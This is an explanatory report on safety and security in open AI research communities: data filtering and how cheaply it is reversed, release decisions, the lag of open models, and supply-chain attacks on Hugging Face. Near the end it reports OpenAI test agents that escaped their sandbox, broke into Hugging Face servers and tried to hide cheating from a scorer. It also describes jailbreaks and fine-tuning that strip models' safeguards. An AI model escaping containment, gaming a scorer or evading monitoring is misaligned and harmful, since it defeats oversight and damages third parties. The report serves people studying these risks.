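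Later experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They hid individual words from the model or stopped it from learning from them. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one thirtieth. Filtering individual words also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than removing documents did.

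Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model has to understand a subject to know when to refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained a model on filtered text while repeatedly training it to be worse at predicting medical text. For a billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as with filtering alone. This is a large gain from a simple change, but it has so far been shown only for a small model and a harmless subject.

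In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. These models read protein sequences instead of sentences, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The filtered models did worse on viruses and about as well as unfiltered ones on everything else, and the gap widened with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than 80 dollars, even in the largest model.

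Maiwald and colleagues also estimated the cost of repeating the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. A single run costs about 50 dollars in computing time, so they say that reversing the safeguard would cost less than 100 dollars. This slightly overstates the result, since the filtered models in that study were still behind the unfiltered ones when the run ended. But another few hundred dollars would not deter anyone serious about causing harm.

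They found that the cost rises with the size of the model and might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. But even a hundredfold increase would bring their highest figure to about 8,000 dollars, which an organised group could easily pay. Suitable data and the skill to use it may be harder to get than computing power. Protein data is mostly public, but data on other subjects may not be, and controlling access to it could be the better safeguard in those fields.

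Rosati and colleagues challenged the central claim of *Deep Ignorance* using the paper's published models. Two sets of weights can give identical answers to every question and still change at different speeds during fine-tuning. With almost no computing, the researchers converted the filtered model into an equivalent form that learns faster. After a short attack, it scored 69.3 per cent on the questions it had been trained on, against 68.9 for the unfiltered model and 58.5 for the filtered model in its original form. They could also slow the unfiltered model's learning until it looked more resistant than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own.

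Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The attack lasted 293 steps, compared with up to 10,000 in the original study, and they repeated it only three times. In the comparison above, only the filtered model received the faster form of the attack, and it still scored 54 per cent against 60 on questions it had not been trained on. Three runs are too few to show whether a gap of that size is real. But Rosati and colleagues show that slow relearning under one kind of attack does not guarantee slow relearning under another. A developer who advertises a model as tamper-resistant after a single test should expect someone to find a faster attack.

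EleutherAI said from the start that it was aiming for resistance, meaning that an attack takes more effort, and not for robustness against an attacker with plenty of good data. On the evidence so far, filtering mostly stops people who have few relevant documents or don't know how to fine-tune a model. That probably covers most people who might ask a model for dangerous help, but not the most capable ones.

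Companies have started to use the idea for very large models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed data about cyberattacks when training Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the safety measures. It still scored higher than its predecessor. Hacking may be an especially hard case because attackers and programmers who fix security holes need much of the same knowledge, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general coding skills.

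### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, later joined 20 other researchers to list what is still missing. Casper and colleagues describe 16 technical problems in making open-weight models safer, in five areas:

| Area | Problems | One thing researchers don't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Whether a filter can separate a harmful skill from a closely related useful one |
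| Training that resists tampering | 3 | How to stop a model from using harmful information that someone gives it, even after fine-tuning |
| Testing models under attack | 4 | Which attacks a test must include to estimate the worst case |
| Releasing models in stages | 3 | Whether a developer can keep part of a model on its own servers without outsiders reconstructing it |
| Tracing models after release | 3 | How to mark a model so that the mark survives later changes |

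Better tests seem to be the most urgent of these. If two groups attack their models in different ways, nobody can tell which safeguard is stronger, and a developer can pick an attack that its model survives. The Evaluation Harness solved a similar problem for ordinary benchmarks. Casper and colleagues mention two early toolkits for tampering tests but say neither covers every known kind of attack.

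A review of the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 found that six mention choosing training data with safety in mind, some in a sentence or two. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with results from hostile fine-tuning before release. OpenAI's researchers also found that filtering had little effect in that model. This is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, and developers publish too few details of their filters for outsiders to work out why the results differ. None of the ten reports mentions training against tampering, releasing a model in stages or tracing it after release. A company may do these things without reporting them, but then nobody else can learn from its results.

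Casper and colleagues doubt that companies have much incentive to develop safeguards for open models. Such a safeguard costs money, can only delay an attacker, and benefits everyone else as much as the company that paid for it. Public institutes and open communities are better placed to do this work, if someone provides the computing power. EleutherAI and FAR.AI, a non-profit safety organisation, now run an accelerator for research on safer pretraining.

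### Ways into the field

Much of this research depends on people who had no job in AI safety when they started. AI Safety Camp has run since 2018 and is now mostly online. An experienced person proposes a project, a handful of newcomers join, and the team works part time for about three months. Apart Research, founded in 2022, holds weekend research competitions that people can join from home or at local meetups, then helps the most promising teams turn their results into papers.

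Arb Research, a consultancy, assessed AI Safety Camp in early 2024 at the organisers' request. It surveyed participants and tracked what they did next. Arb estimated that 5 to 10 per cent had become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of 12,000 to 30,000 dollars per researcher. For comparison, it estimated that a year's training grant for one person cost about 53,000 dollars.

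That is cheap if the estimate is right. The estimate also implies that at least nine in ten participants either didn't become safety researchers or would have done so anyway. It depends partly on people's guesses about what they would have done without the camp, and those who enjoyed it may give it too much credit. The organisers can't easily improve the estimate without randomly turning away suitable applicants and tracking them for several years.

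Apart's figures measure activity more than effect. By its own count in 2025, more than 3,000 people had taken part in its events, and its programmes had led to about 20 peer-reviewed papers. Roughly one paper for every 150 participants isn't a bad rate for a weekend event, but it doesn't show how many of the authors would have written a similar paper elsewhere. The effect of EleutherAI's Summer of Open AI Research is hard to judge for the same reason, because nobody tracked what the several hundred rejected applicants went on to do.

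*Deep Ignorance* gives some idea of what such programmes can do. Kyle O'Brien, who led the pretraining and filtering, received part of his funding from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge for people entering AI safety research. O'Brien also had EleutherAI's donated processors and advice from its senior staff, so a fellowship alone would not have been enough. The logit lens was developed without such a programme. Courses and camps probably matter most to people who can do the work but don't know anyone in the field, and those people are the hardest to count.

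### Do the same tools speed up AI development?

Developers can also use most of these tools to make models more capable. They can run the Evaluation Harness to check whether a change to training has raised a model's scores. Pythia can help them learn which text is worth training on, and understanding how models work internally may help them design better ones. Critics therefore argue that open safety research shortens the time available to make AI safe, whatever its authors intend.

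The usual reply is that the leading companies already have their own versions of these tools, often better ones, while outside researchers have nothing else. EleutherAI says that for-profit companies should not be the only ones to decide the technology's future, and that independent researchers must be able to study it. If open communities stopped, the companies would carry on at much the same speed and fewer people could check their work.

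This argument is convincing for Pythia and the logit lens. Pythia, a set of small models from 2023, is very useful to a student with one graphics processor but not to a company training a model a hundred times larger. The argument is less convincing for the Harness, which saves small developers months of work, and for GPT-NeoX, which is for training models. Big companies also use open work, having adopted rotary embeddings, YaRN and Muon very quickly.

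No available figure shows how the benefits are split between safety research and other AI work. EleutherAI reports more than 100 million downloads of its models and over 200 papers from its research, but a download count doesn't distinguish safety researchers from people building chatbots. The balance probably has to be judged tool by tool. A method that makes every model cheaper to train needs much stronger justification than one that only helps people study how models work internally.

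Data filtering is the easiest to defend on this point, because its purpose is to make a model less capable at something. But it could also be misused for censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a government could use the same methods to keep a historical event or a political view out of a model. A word list is enough to remove a particular event. Removing a viewpoint takes a more sophisticated filter, but better language models are making such filters easier to build. The omissions can also spread to other models, since developers who train on a public dataset may not know what someone has removed from it.

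This applies directly to EleutherAI, whose datasets are widely used. The best protection is to publish how a filter works, as O'Brien and colleagues did, so that others can check what it removes. They released their code and models but withheld the collection of documents the filter had caught, which would have been a convenient source for people who wanted to misuse the information.

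## When should an open community withhold a result?

Open communities seldom withhold anything, although the *Deep Ignorance* team did withhold the documents its filter caught. Some critics think communities should withhold results more often. The argument for withholding a result rests on four claims: the result would help someone dangerous, that person could not easily get the same help elsewhere, nobody can undo a release, and people can remove any safeguards that come with it.

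### Four claims and their weak points

Open models can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to find the weaknesses and produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Casper and colleagues also describe harm outside the laboratory, where people who make synthetic images of child sexual abuse now mostly use modified open-weight image models.

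The same openness helps defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used the model's previous version, GLM-5.2, to investigate a security breach involving OpenAI's models after leading American models declined to help. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model also let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the best available. Outside scrutiny is a strong reason to publish a general-purpose model, which will have faults that its makers miss, but a weak reason to publish dangerous instructions. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers also benefit unequally, because defenders have to get each fix to millions of people, while an attacker only needs to find someone who hasn't installed it.

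Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and public information already make possible, so it may be low even for a dangerous result. It is a sensible standard, because without it a group would have to suppress even chemistry textbooks. But it works badly when many developers apply it one after another. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that their model added little risk, while the total risk keeps growing.

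Nobody can undo an open release, and Casper and colleagues illustrate why this matters with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. People download OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, more than three million times a month. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

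Researchers often want releases to be permanent so that they can repeat old experiments. A release also matters less if the model soon becomes ordinary. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Five years later, Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could train a similar model from scratch for about 20 dollars. This reassurance does not extend to facts, because instructions for making a pathogen that work today will still work in five years.

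Safeguards on open weights are easy to remove. Users can skip the separate programs that screen requests and answers, and they can undo a model's training to refuse by fine-tuning it. Casper and colleagues found thousands of text models that people had fine-tuned for this purpose and shared. An attacker may not even need to fine-tune GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

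They published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but others had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2. The model refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

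Closed models have this problem too. Some of the attacks Casper and colleagues cite worked through services that let customers fine-tune a closed model. But a company that notices such an attack can shut down the service or ban the customer.

Critics of withholding also ask who would still have the result. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) observe that people who oppose releasing large models don't propose to stop using them, only to stop others from using them. Black and colleagues think governments and companies rich enough to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. This is a good reason to distrust a company that claims only it can be trusted, and to want outsiders to be able to check its work. It is a weaker reason to publish any particular result, because giving everybody a hacking tool does not stop a powerful company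 from misusing its own.

### How far behind are open models?

Whether a dangerous person could get the same help elsewhere depends largely on which models are free to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each major open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

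Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average had been about three months the previous October, according to its *Open-weight models*, so open models don't seem to be catching up overall.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of test, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as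 a closed model released almost seven months before it.

| Measured by | Subject | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best since January, on average | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

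AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed on its tests. Its later work suggests that the gap has since held roughly steady while open models have become much more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. They performed about equally well, though neither completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months later, in November.

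The lag depends a lot on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. Another limitation is that AISI's simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Those models matter for predicting what comes next, but not much for assessing marginal risk, because the public can't use them.

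Even the longest of these lags is under a year. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, anyone who wants to do it without supervision will probably be able to use an open model within months.

### What can a delay of a few months achieve?

If a group has a result that somebody else will publish in six months, keeping it secret forever prevents at most six months of misuse, the same as delaying publication by six months. After that, the group only loses the benefits of publishing. A delay is worthwhile if it prevents more harm each month than the good it holds up, or if people use the time to build defences that last.

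Anthropic tried to give defenders more time in this way in April 2026, when it released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations that defend important software. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model, and that GLM-5.3 ended this head start after about five months. That is a substantial benefit from a short delay. However, finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it, and fixes take time to reach users, which is why the Firefox experiment worked.

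Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it was already too late to restrict such abilities to people with good intentions. Uren was right about the direction but a little early, because the best open model was still months behind in AISI's tests that summer.

Open communities are in a different position from Anthropic because their models trail both closed models and other open ones. Someone looking for dangerous help would download Kimi rather than Marin's Snowball. Withholding Snowball would therefore protect hardly anyone, and it would deprive researchers of its data and training logs.

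But these measurements cover only models, and communities also publish data and methods. A new way to remove safeguards that needs little computing power would work on the strongest open model the same day, and an organised collection of papers on how to make a pathogen more dangerous might be usable with that model just as quickly. Volunteers can produce either with very little computing power. A project's size is therefore a poor guide to its risk, and a community that worries mainly about its largest training runs is probably focusing on the wrong projects. Methods that make all models cheaper or more capable, such as Muon, are harder to judge, because their effect on safety is indirect and companies may find them anyway.

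The lag could also change, because it depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to give away their best models. If they stopped, a community's weights would matter more than they do now. Deciding to publish because someone else would is also somewhat circular, since someone will always publish if every group reasons this way.

### What Leahy, EleutherAI and BigScience decided

In 2019, shortly before EleutherAI existed, Connor Leahy spent about two weeks building a copy of the largest GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI was withholding. He planned to publish the copy but held it back after people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, persuaded him that publishing would set a bad precedent. In *Addendum*, Leahy wrote that the copy was imperfect but might still be a "shortcut" for someone who wanted to build a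 more powerful model.

That August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released their own copy of the model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate, and their copy was evidence that it wasn't. OpenAI published the original in November. Leahy's restraint therefore kept a model of this size from the public for a couple of months at most. But his reason concerned how developers should behave with more dangerous models later, so the short delay doesn't settle whether his restraint was worthwhile.

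A year later, Leahy helped start EleutherAI to build an open GPT-3. This was partly a reversal, but the group had thought about the risks. EleutherAI's *why release a large language model* gives three reasons. First, safety researchers needed access to large models, and GPT-3 had existed for some time without causing a catastrophe, so it seemed better to study models of that size before more dangerous ones arrived. Second, withholding the model would achieve little, because most of the damage came when OpenAI's paper showed that a simple method worked if someone paid for enough computing. Third, the group thought society had to learn to cope with machine-written text, much as it had with Photoshop.

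EleutherAI said that the paper had done over 99 per cent of the damage. That figure is a guess, but the reasoning behind it was sound, since several well-funded companies were already training similar models. Black and colleagues made a related argument when they released GPT-NeoX-20B. They argued that the organisations working hardest on new capabilities already had stronger models, so the release would most benefit people with less money and equipment.

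The weakest part of the case is EleutherAI's assumption that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would do nearly all the harm. It also assumed that nobody could keep the technology from them. This leaves out people with bad intentions but little skill or money, who didn't matter much when a language model could barely write a consistent page but matter more now that a model can produce a working attack on a browser for 1,000 dollars.

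EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Black and colleagues wrote that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". They were right, because most of their reasons for releasing the model apply only to a group that is behind others in the field.

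BigScience let anyone download BLOOM but attached conditions. In the licence, BigScience said it wanted to balance open science with responsibility, and cited its ethical charter. According to SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide*, people may not use the model for illegal, discriminatory or harmful purposes, and anyone who publishes a modified version must pass on the same restrictions. *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, by Responsible AI Licenses, explains that the restrictions do not cover the source code, which was already under an ordinary open-source licence. The drafters later adapted the licence for other kinds of model, including ones that make images. By June 2025, about 77,000 models on Hugging Face, roughly 4 per cent of the total, had licences of this family.

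BigScience member yjernite opened the public thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License* by describing the licence as the product of several conversations among participants and inviting comments. One user replied with a "serious concern" about a clause on generating or spreading content. The clause covers posts, articles, tweets and chatbots, so it applies to many people who mean no harm.

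It is also unclear who could enforce the licence. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, imagines that a company improves a BigScience model and somebody uses the improved version to harass a person online. No court had decided whether the victim or BigScience could sue under the licence, or whether the company would have to. BigScience had no legal entity of its own, which would have made enforcement harder. A licence like this probably influences companies with lawyers and gives a website grounds to remove a model, but it won't stop an anonymous attacker who already intends to break the law.

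### Reviewing public conversations

EleutherAI could think about releasing GPT-NeoX-20B for months because it was a single finished model with a release date. Phang and colleagues admit that EleutherAI considers its major releases seriously, but the nature of open research means "we cannot apply similar scrutiny to all discussion". For those discussions, EleutherAI relies on members to be careful about what they share.

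Someone who posts a half-formed idea on a public channel has published it before anyone can consider whether it should be shared. A moderator can delete the message, but people who have read it may remember it or have saved screenshots. Often nobody can tell at that stage whether the idea is dangerous. Research into how a model works may reveal a way to make it more capable, and the first person to notice may not be the one who posted the idea. Asking for advice in public is also difficult, because a question about whether something is too dangerous to discuss will attract readers.

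After leaving EleutherAI, Leahy said the group had been very good at not publicising every discovery, but that there were obvious limits to containing information in such an open group. His claim about its discretion is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because they can't see what the group withheld. Information is hard to contain partly because of the same habits that make EleutherAI useful. If members had to clear each remark with a moderator, they would probably stop mentioning failed experiments and half-checked hunches, most of which are harmless.

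### Staged release, vetted access and private channels

A staged release gives a group an option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The developer first gives out a smaller version or limited access and watches what people do with it. Casper and colleagues think this lets developers notice unexpected uses and change their plans while they still can. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. It completed the plan even after others had published larger models, to give later developers an example of the whole process.

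A more recent staged release was less encouraging. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 as a service in August 2026 and delayed the weights to finish its safety work. The weights were public by mid-September, and Anthropic's tests later that month got past the safeguards most of the time. Staging a release is useful only if the developer is prepared to halt the next stage because of what it finds.

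In a staged release, whoever controls the files decides when each stage ends. A short wait reduces openness only modestly, although outsiders can't study the weights in the meantime. A volunteer group can manage a delay if a few trusted people hold the only copies, but to offer limited access it must also run the model on its own servers and read the logs, which takes money and staff. Staging is hardest for a project like Marin, whose whole purpose is to let people follow a model while it trains.

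With vetted access, a group gives data or weights only to people it has approved. Somebody has to check who the applicants are and why they want access, which is difficult in a community where people work under nicknames. Vetting also tends to favour applicants from known universities. Masakhane set no entry requirements because few people in its region could meet them, and a vetting panel would introduce such requirements.

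Vetting also fails if one approved person shares the files. Meta released its first LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta could not prevent this even with a legal department, so a volunteer group has little chance. Vetting works better when users send requests to a model on the developer's machines, as with Mythos, because the developer can cut off their access. A volunteer group might be able to rely on personal trust to share a small dataset that only a few known researchers need.

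Private channels are easier to set up. LAION already does much of its research in private threads, though mainly to prepare work for the public. Conjecture, the company that Leahy co-founded, has a more deliberate system for information that could cause harm if it spread. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* requires staff to mark every project as secret (for selected individuals), private (for selected groups) or public. Under its *Information Hazard Policy*, an appointed coordinator and the project's leader set the level when a project starts. The policy lists EleutherAI's public Discord channels among the places where anything staff share becomes permanently public.

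Conjecture decides whether to keep a project private before the work begins, when there is nothing yet to leak, and it can open the project later. A community could do the same for the few subjects it already knows to be sensitive, such as biological threats, and leave everything else public. The maintainers would decide who joins the private projects. Newcomers could not learn from those projects, and fewer people would spot mistakes. Conjecture can dismiss an employee who leaks, but a community can only remove a volunteer from the server, so it would have to keep the group small and choose people with a long record. Research kept in a private channel also loses the legal protection that export rules give to published research.

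### Questions about data that the researcher never sees

EleutherAI and OpenMined, an organisation that makes software for working with private data, tested a way to let outsiders study a dataset without giving them a copy. EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text, along with a private collection from AISI with a lot of sensitive biology. EleutherAI played the role of a developer that did not want to publish its training data, and an outside evaluator tried to find out whether the data covered particular biological agents.

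The evaluator first received mock data, with the same structure as the real documents but none of their content. This was enough to write a search program and check that it ran. The evaluator then sent the program to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes. After approving it, EleutherAI ran the program on the real data, inspected the results, and sent the evaluator a summary without the documents.

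The searches were for three fairly harmless agents that stood in for dangerous ones. The searches ranked documents by how often a term appeared, giving more weight to terms that were rare across the dataset.

| Search term | Relevant documents that the search found | Results that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| RSV (a common respiratory virus) | 60% | 11% |
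| influenza | 57% | 21% |

Searches this crude can show that a subject is present, which was all the evaluator needed to know, but they can't reliably show that it is absent, since the search for influenza missed more than two-fifths of the relevant documents. A better search method would help, and the software can run any analysis written in Python. But evaluators who can't see the data can't tell what a search has missed, so EleutherAI advises them to measure the accuracy of their method on other data first.

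The data's owner decides which questions to allow, so a developer could refuse any that would reveal something it wants to hide. It could also run an approved program on a cleaner dataset than the one it used for training. EleutherAI lists proving that the right program ran on the right data as work still to do. Outsiders also can't browse the data, and people often find problems in a dataset by reading parts of it without a particular question in mind.

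Of these methods, remote queries are the most realistic for a small group to enforce, because the data never leaves its machine. They would suit material like the documents that the *Deep Ignorance* filter caught, which other researchers may have good reasons to study. But someone has to maintain the server and read every program closely enough to notice one that hides pieces of the text in its results. In the trial, a search flagged about 60 documents, and staff could check the output by hand. With hundreds of requests a month, a volunteer group would probably fall behind or start approving programs without reading them properly.

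## How can open participation be exploited?

Reviewers who approve work without reading it properly also create a security problem, because in an open project an attacker may have submitted it. Most communities don't check who their contributors are. People can join EleutherAI's Discord server or propose a change to Marin's code under a made-up name, and only a few maintainers have the authority and knowledge to check what they send. Users then install the result because they trust the project. Thousands of people run the Evaluation Harness, many of them probably on machines that also hold unpublished research and the passwords to expensive computing clusters.

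An attacker can slowly earn permission to change software that people already use, or quickly publish a harmful file that looks useful. The clearest example of the slow method comes from open-source software outside AI.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools included in many versions of Linux. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and was still maintaining the project without pay years later. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless change in October 2021. The changes that followed over the next few months also look harmless in hindsight.

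In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work. A second person, Dennis Ens, joined in. Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems and reminded them that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy but said "the community desires more" and suggested handing part of the work to someone else. Many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data, so the attacker probably invented these people to pressure Collin.

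It worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. The Intercept (2024) notes that nobody else had to approve the changes. Jia Tan began publishing the official releases in March 2023 and took over the project's website in January 2024.

The attack came in February 2024, more than two years after the first contribution. Jia Tan hid harmful code in test files, which reviewers don't expect to be able to read. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public source code. On several popular versions of Linux, the attacker could then have run commands on a server without logging in.

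Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the attack by accident. He was trying to make a computer run faster when he noticed a program using more processing power than it should. Test versions of Debian and Fedora, two of the main Linux systems, had already included the new release. Freund warned Debian privately on 28 March 2024 and told the public the next day. On the day of the private warning, Jia Tan was asking Ubuntu, another popular system, to adopt the release.

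This case is awkward for open communities because Jia Tan behaved like an ideal volunteer. Many projects choose maintainers by giving newcomers small jobs and then trusting them with larger ones, much as Scotti recommends for research on Discord. This process filters out people who lack skill or patience, but Jia Tan had both. Collin was also tired and had nobody to share the work with, which is common in AI research too. The interpretability libraries TransformerLens and SAELens each began with one or two people.

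### Harmful files in model repositories

Uploading a harmful model takes much less patience. Hugging Face is the obvious place to do it, since anyone can open an account and publish a file there.

Some file formats can hold code alongside a model's weights, and that code may run as soon as someone loads the file. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a tool that runs each model in isolation and monitors what it does to the computer. They tested 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in about six weeks of spring 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face, or roughly one in 2,600 of the models they tested from that site.

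Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so some of the others may have been demonstrations. One of the two gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when Ali and Case found it.

Existing scanners mostly check files against a list of suspicious instructions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses in its own checks, caught 56 per cent of the 41 models, and the best of the four scanners caught 93 per cent. Attackers can run the same scanners on their own files before uploading them. The comparison favours Ali and Case's tool, though, because it includes only models the tool caught.

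An attacker can also make a fake look popular. In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS copied the page of OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter release and added instructions to run a program. On Windows, the program installed software that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord logins. The security company HiddenLayer reports in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The company thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the accounts that liked the fake had names in one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits.

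Nobody knows how many real people ran the program before Hugging Face removed it. But the theft of Discord logins is a particular worry for communities that work on Discord. An attacker who stole a maintainer's accounts could skip the two years that Jia Tan spent earning trust.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, partly by using leaked logins. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well some of its models could hack. For the test, it had turned off many of the safeguards that its public products have, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got online anyway through a shared service for installing software, which they also used as a message board.

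On 10 July one agent found 14 access tokens (which work much like passwords) that Hugging Face users had left exposed in a public dataset. Agents then uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in how the site processes them. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

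About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face thought they were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, concluded that the agents could already produce them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two firms found the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could hide their cheating from it. This did not help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to evade.

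Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before announcing it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

OpenAI took longer to notice, although it had more warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and responders traced it to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI as a customer.

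OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, nine days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found it when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face logins it had come across in its own investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it already had.

The known damage was small compared with the access the agents had. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models, datasets or apps. It later said that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to the tests (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The agents were also fairly careful with destructive commands. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that whenever they sent one to the cloud system, they used a setting that only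 simulates the result (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

### Many communities, one host

An intruder with other aims might have tried to alter a popular model. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01 per cent of the total, account for 49.6 per cent of downloads, so changing a single file could affect a large number of people. EleutherAI, BigScience and Marin all publish models there, but they have no say in how the company protects its servers and depend on it to tell them when something goes wrong. The July break-in was not the first. Dataconomy (2024) reported that someone had gained access to Spaces, the site's service for sharing apps, and might have seen passwords and keys that users had stored there.

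A community can protect itself a little by keeping a copy of its models on another site and publishing a fingerprint of each file somewhere else. A fingerprint is a short code, calculated from the file's contents, that changes if anyone alters the file. Both measures take little effort, but the fingerprint only helps people who check it, and many won't. A small project that left Hugging Face altogether would lose most of its audience.

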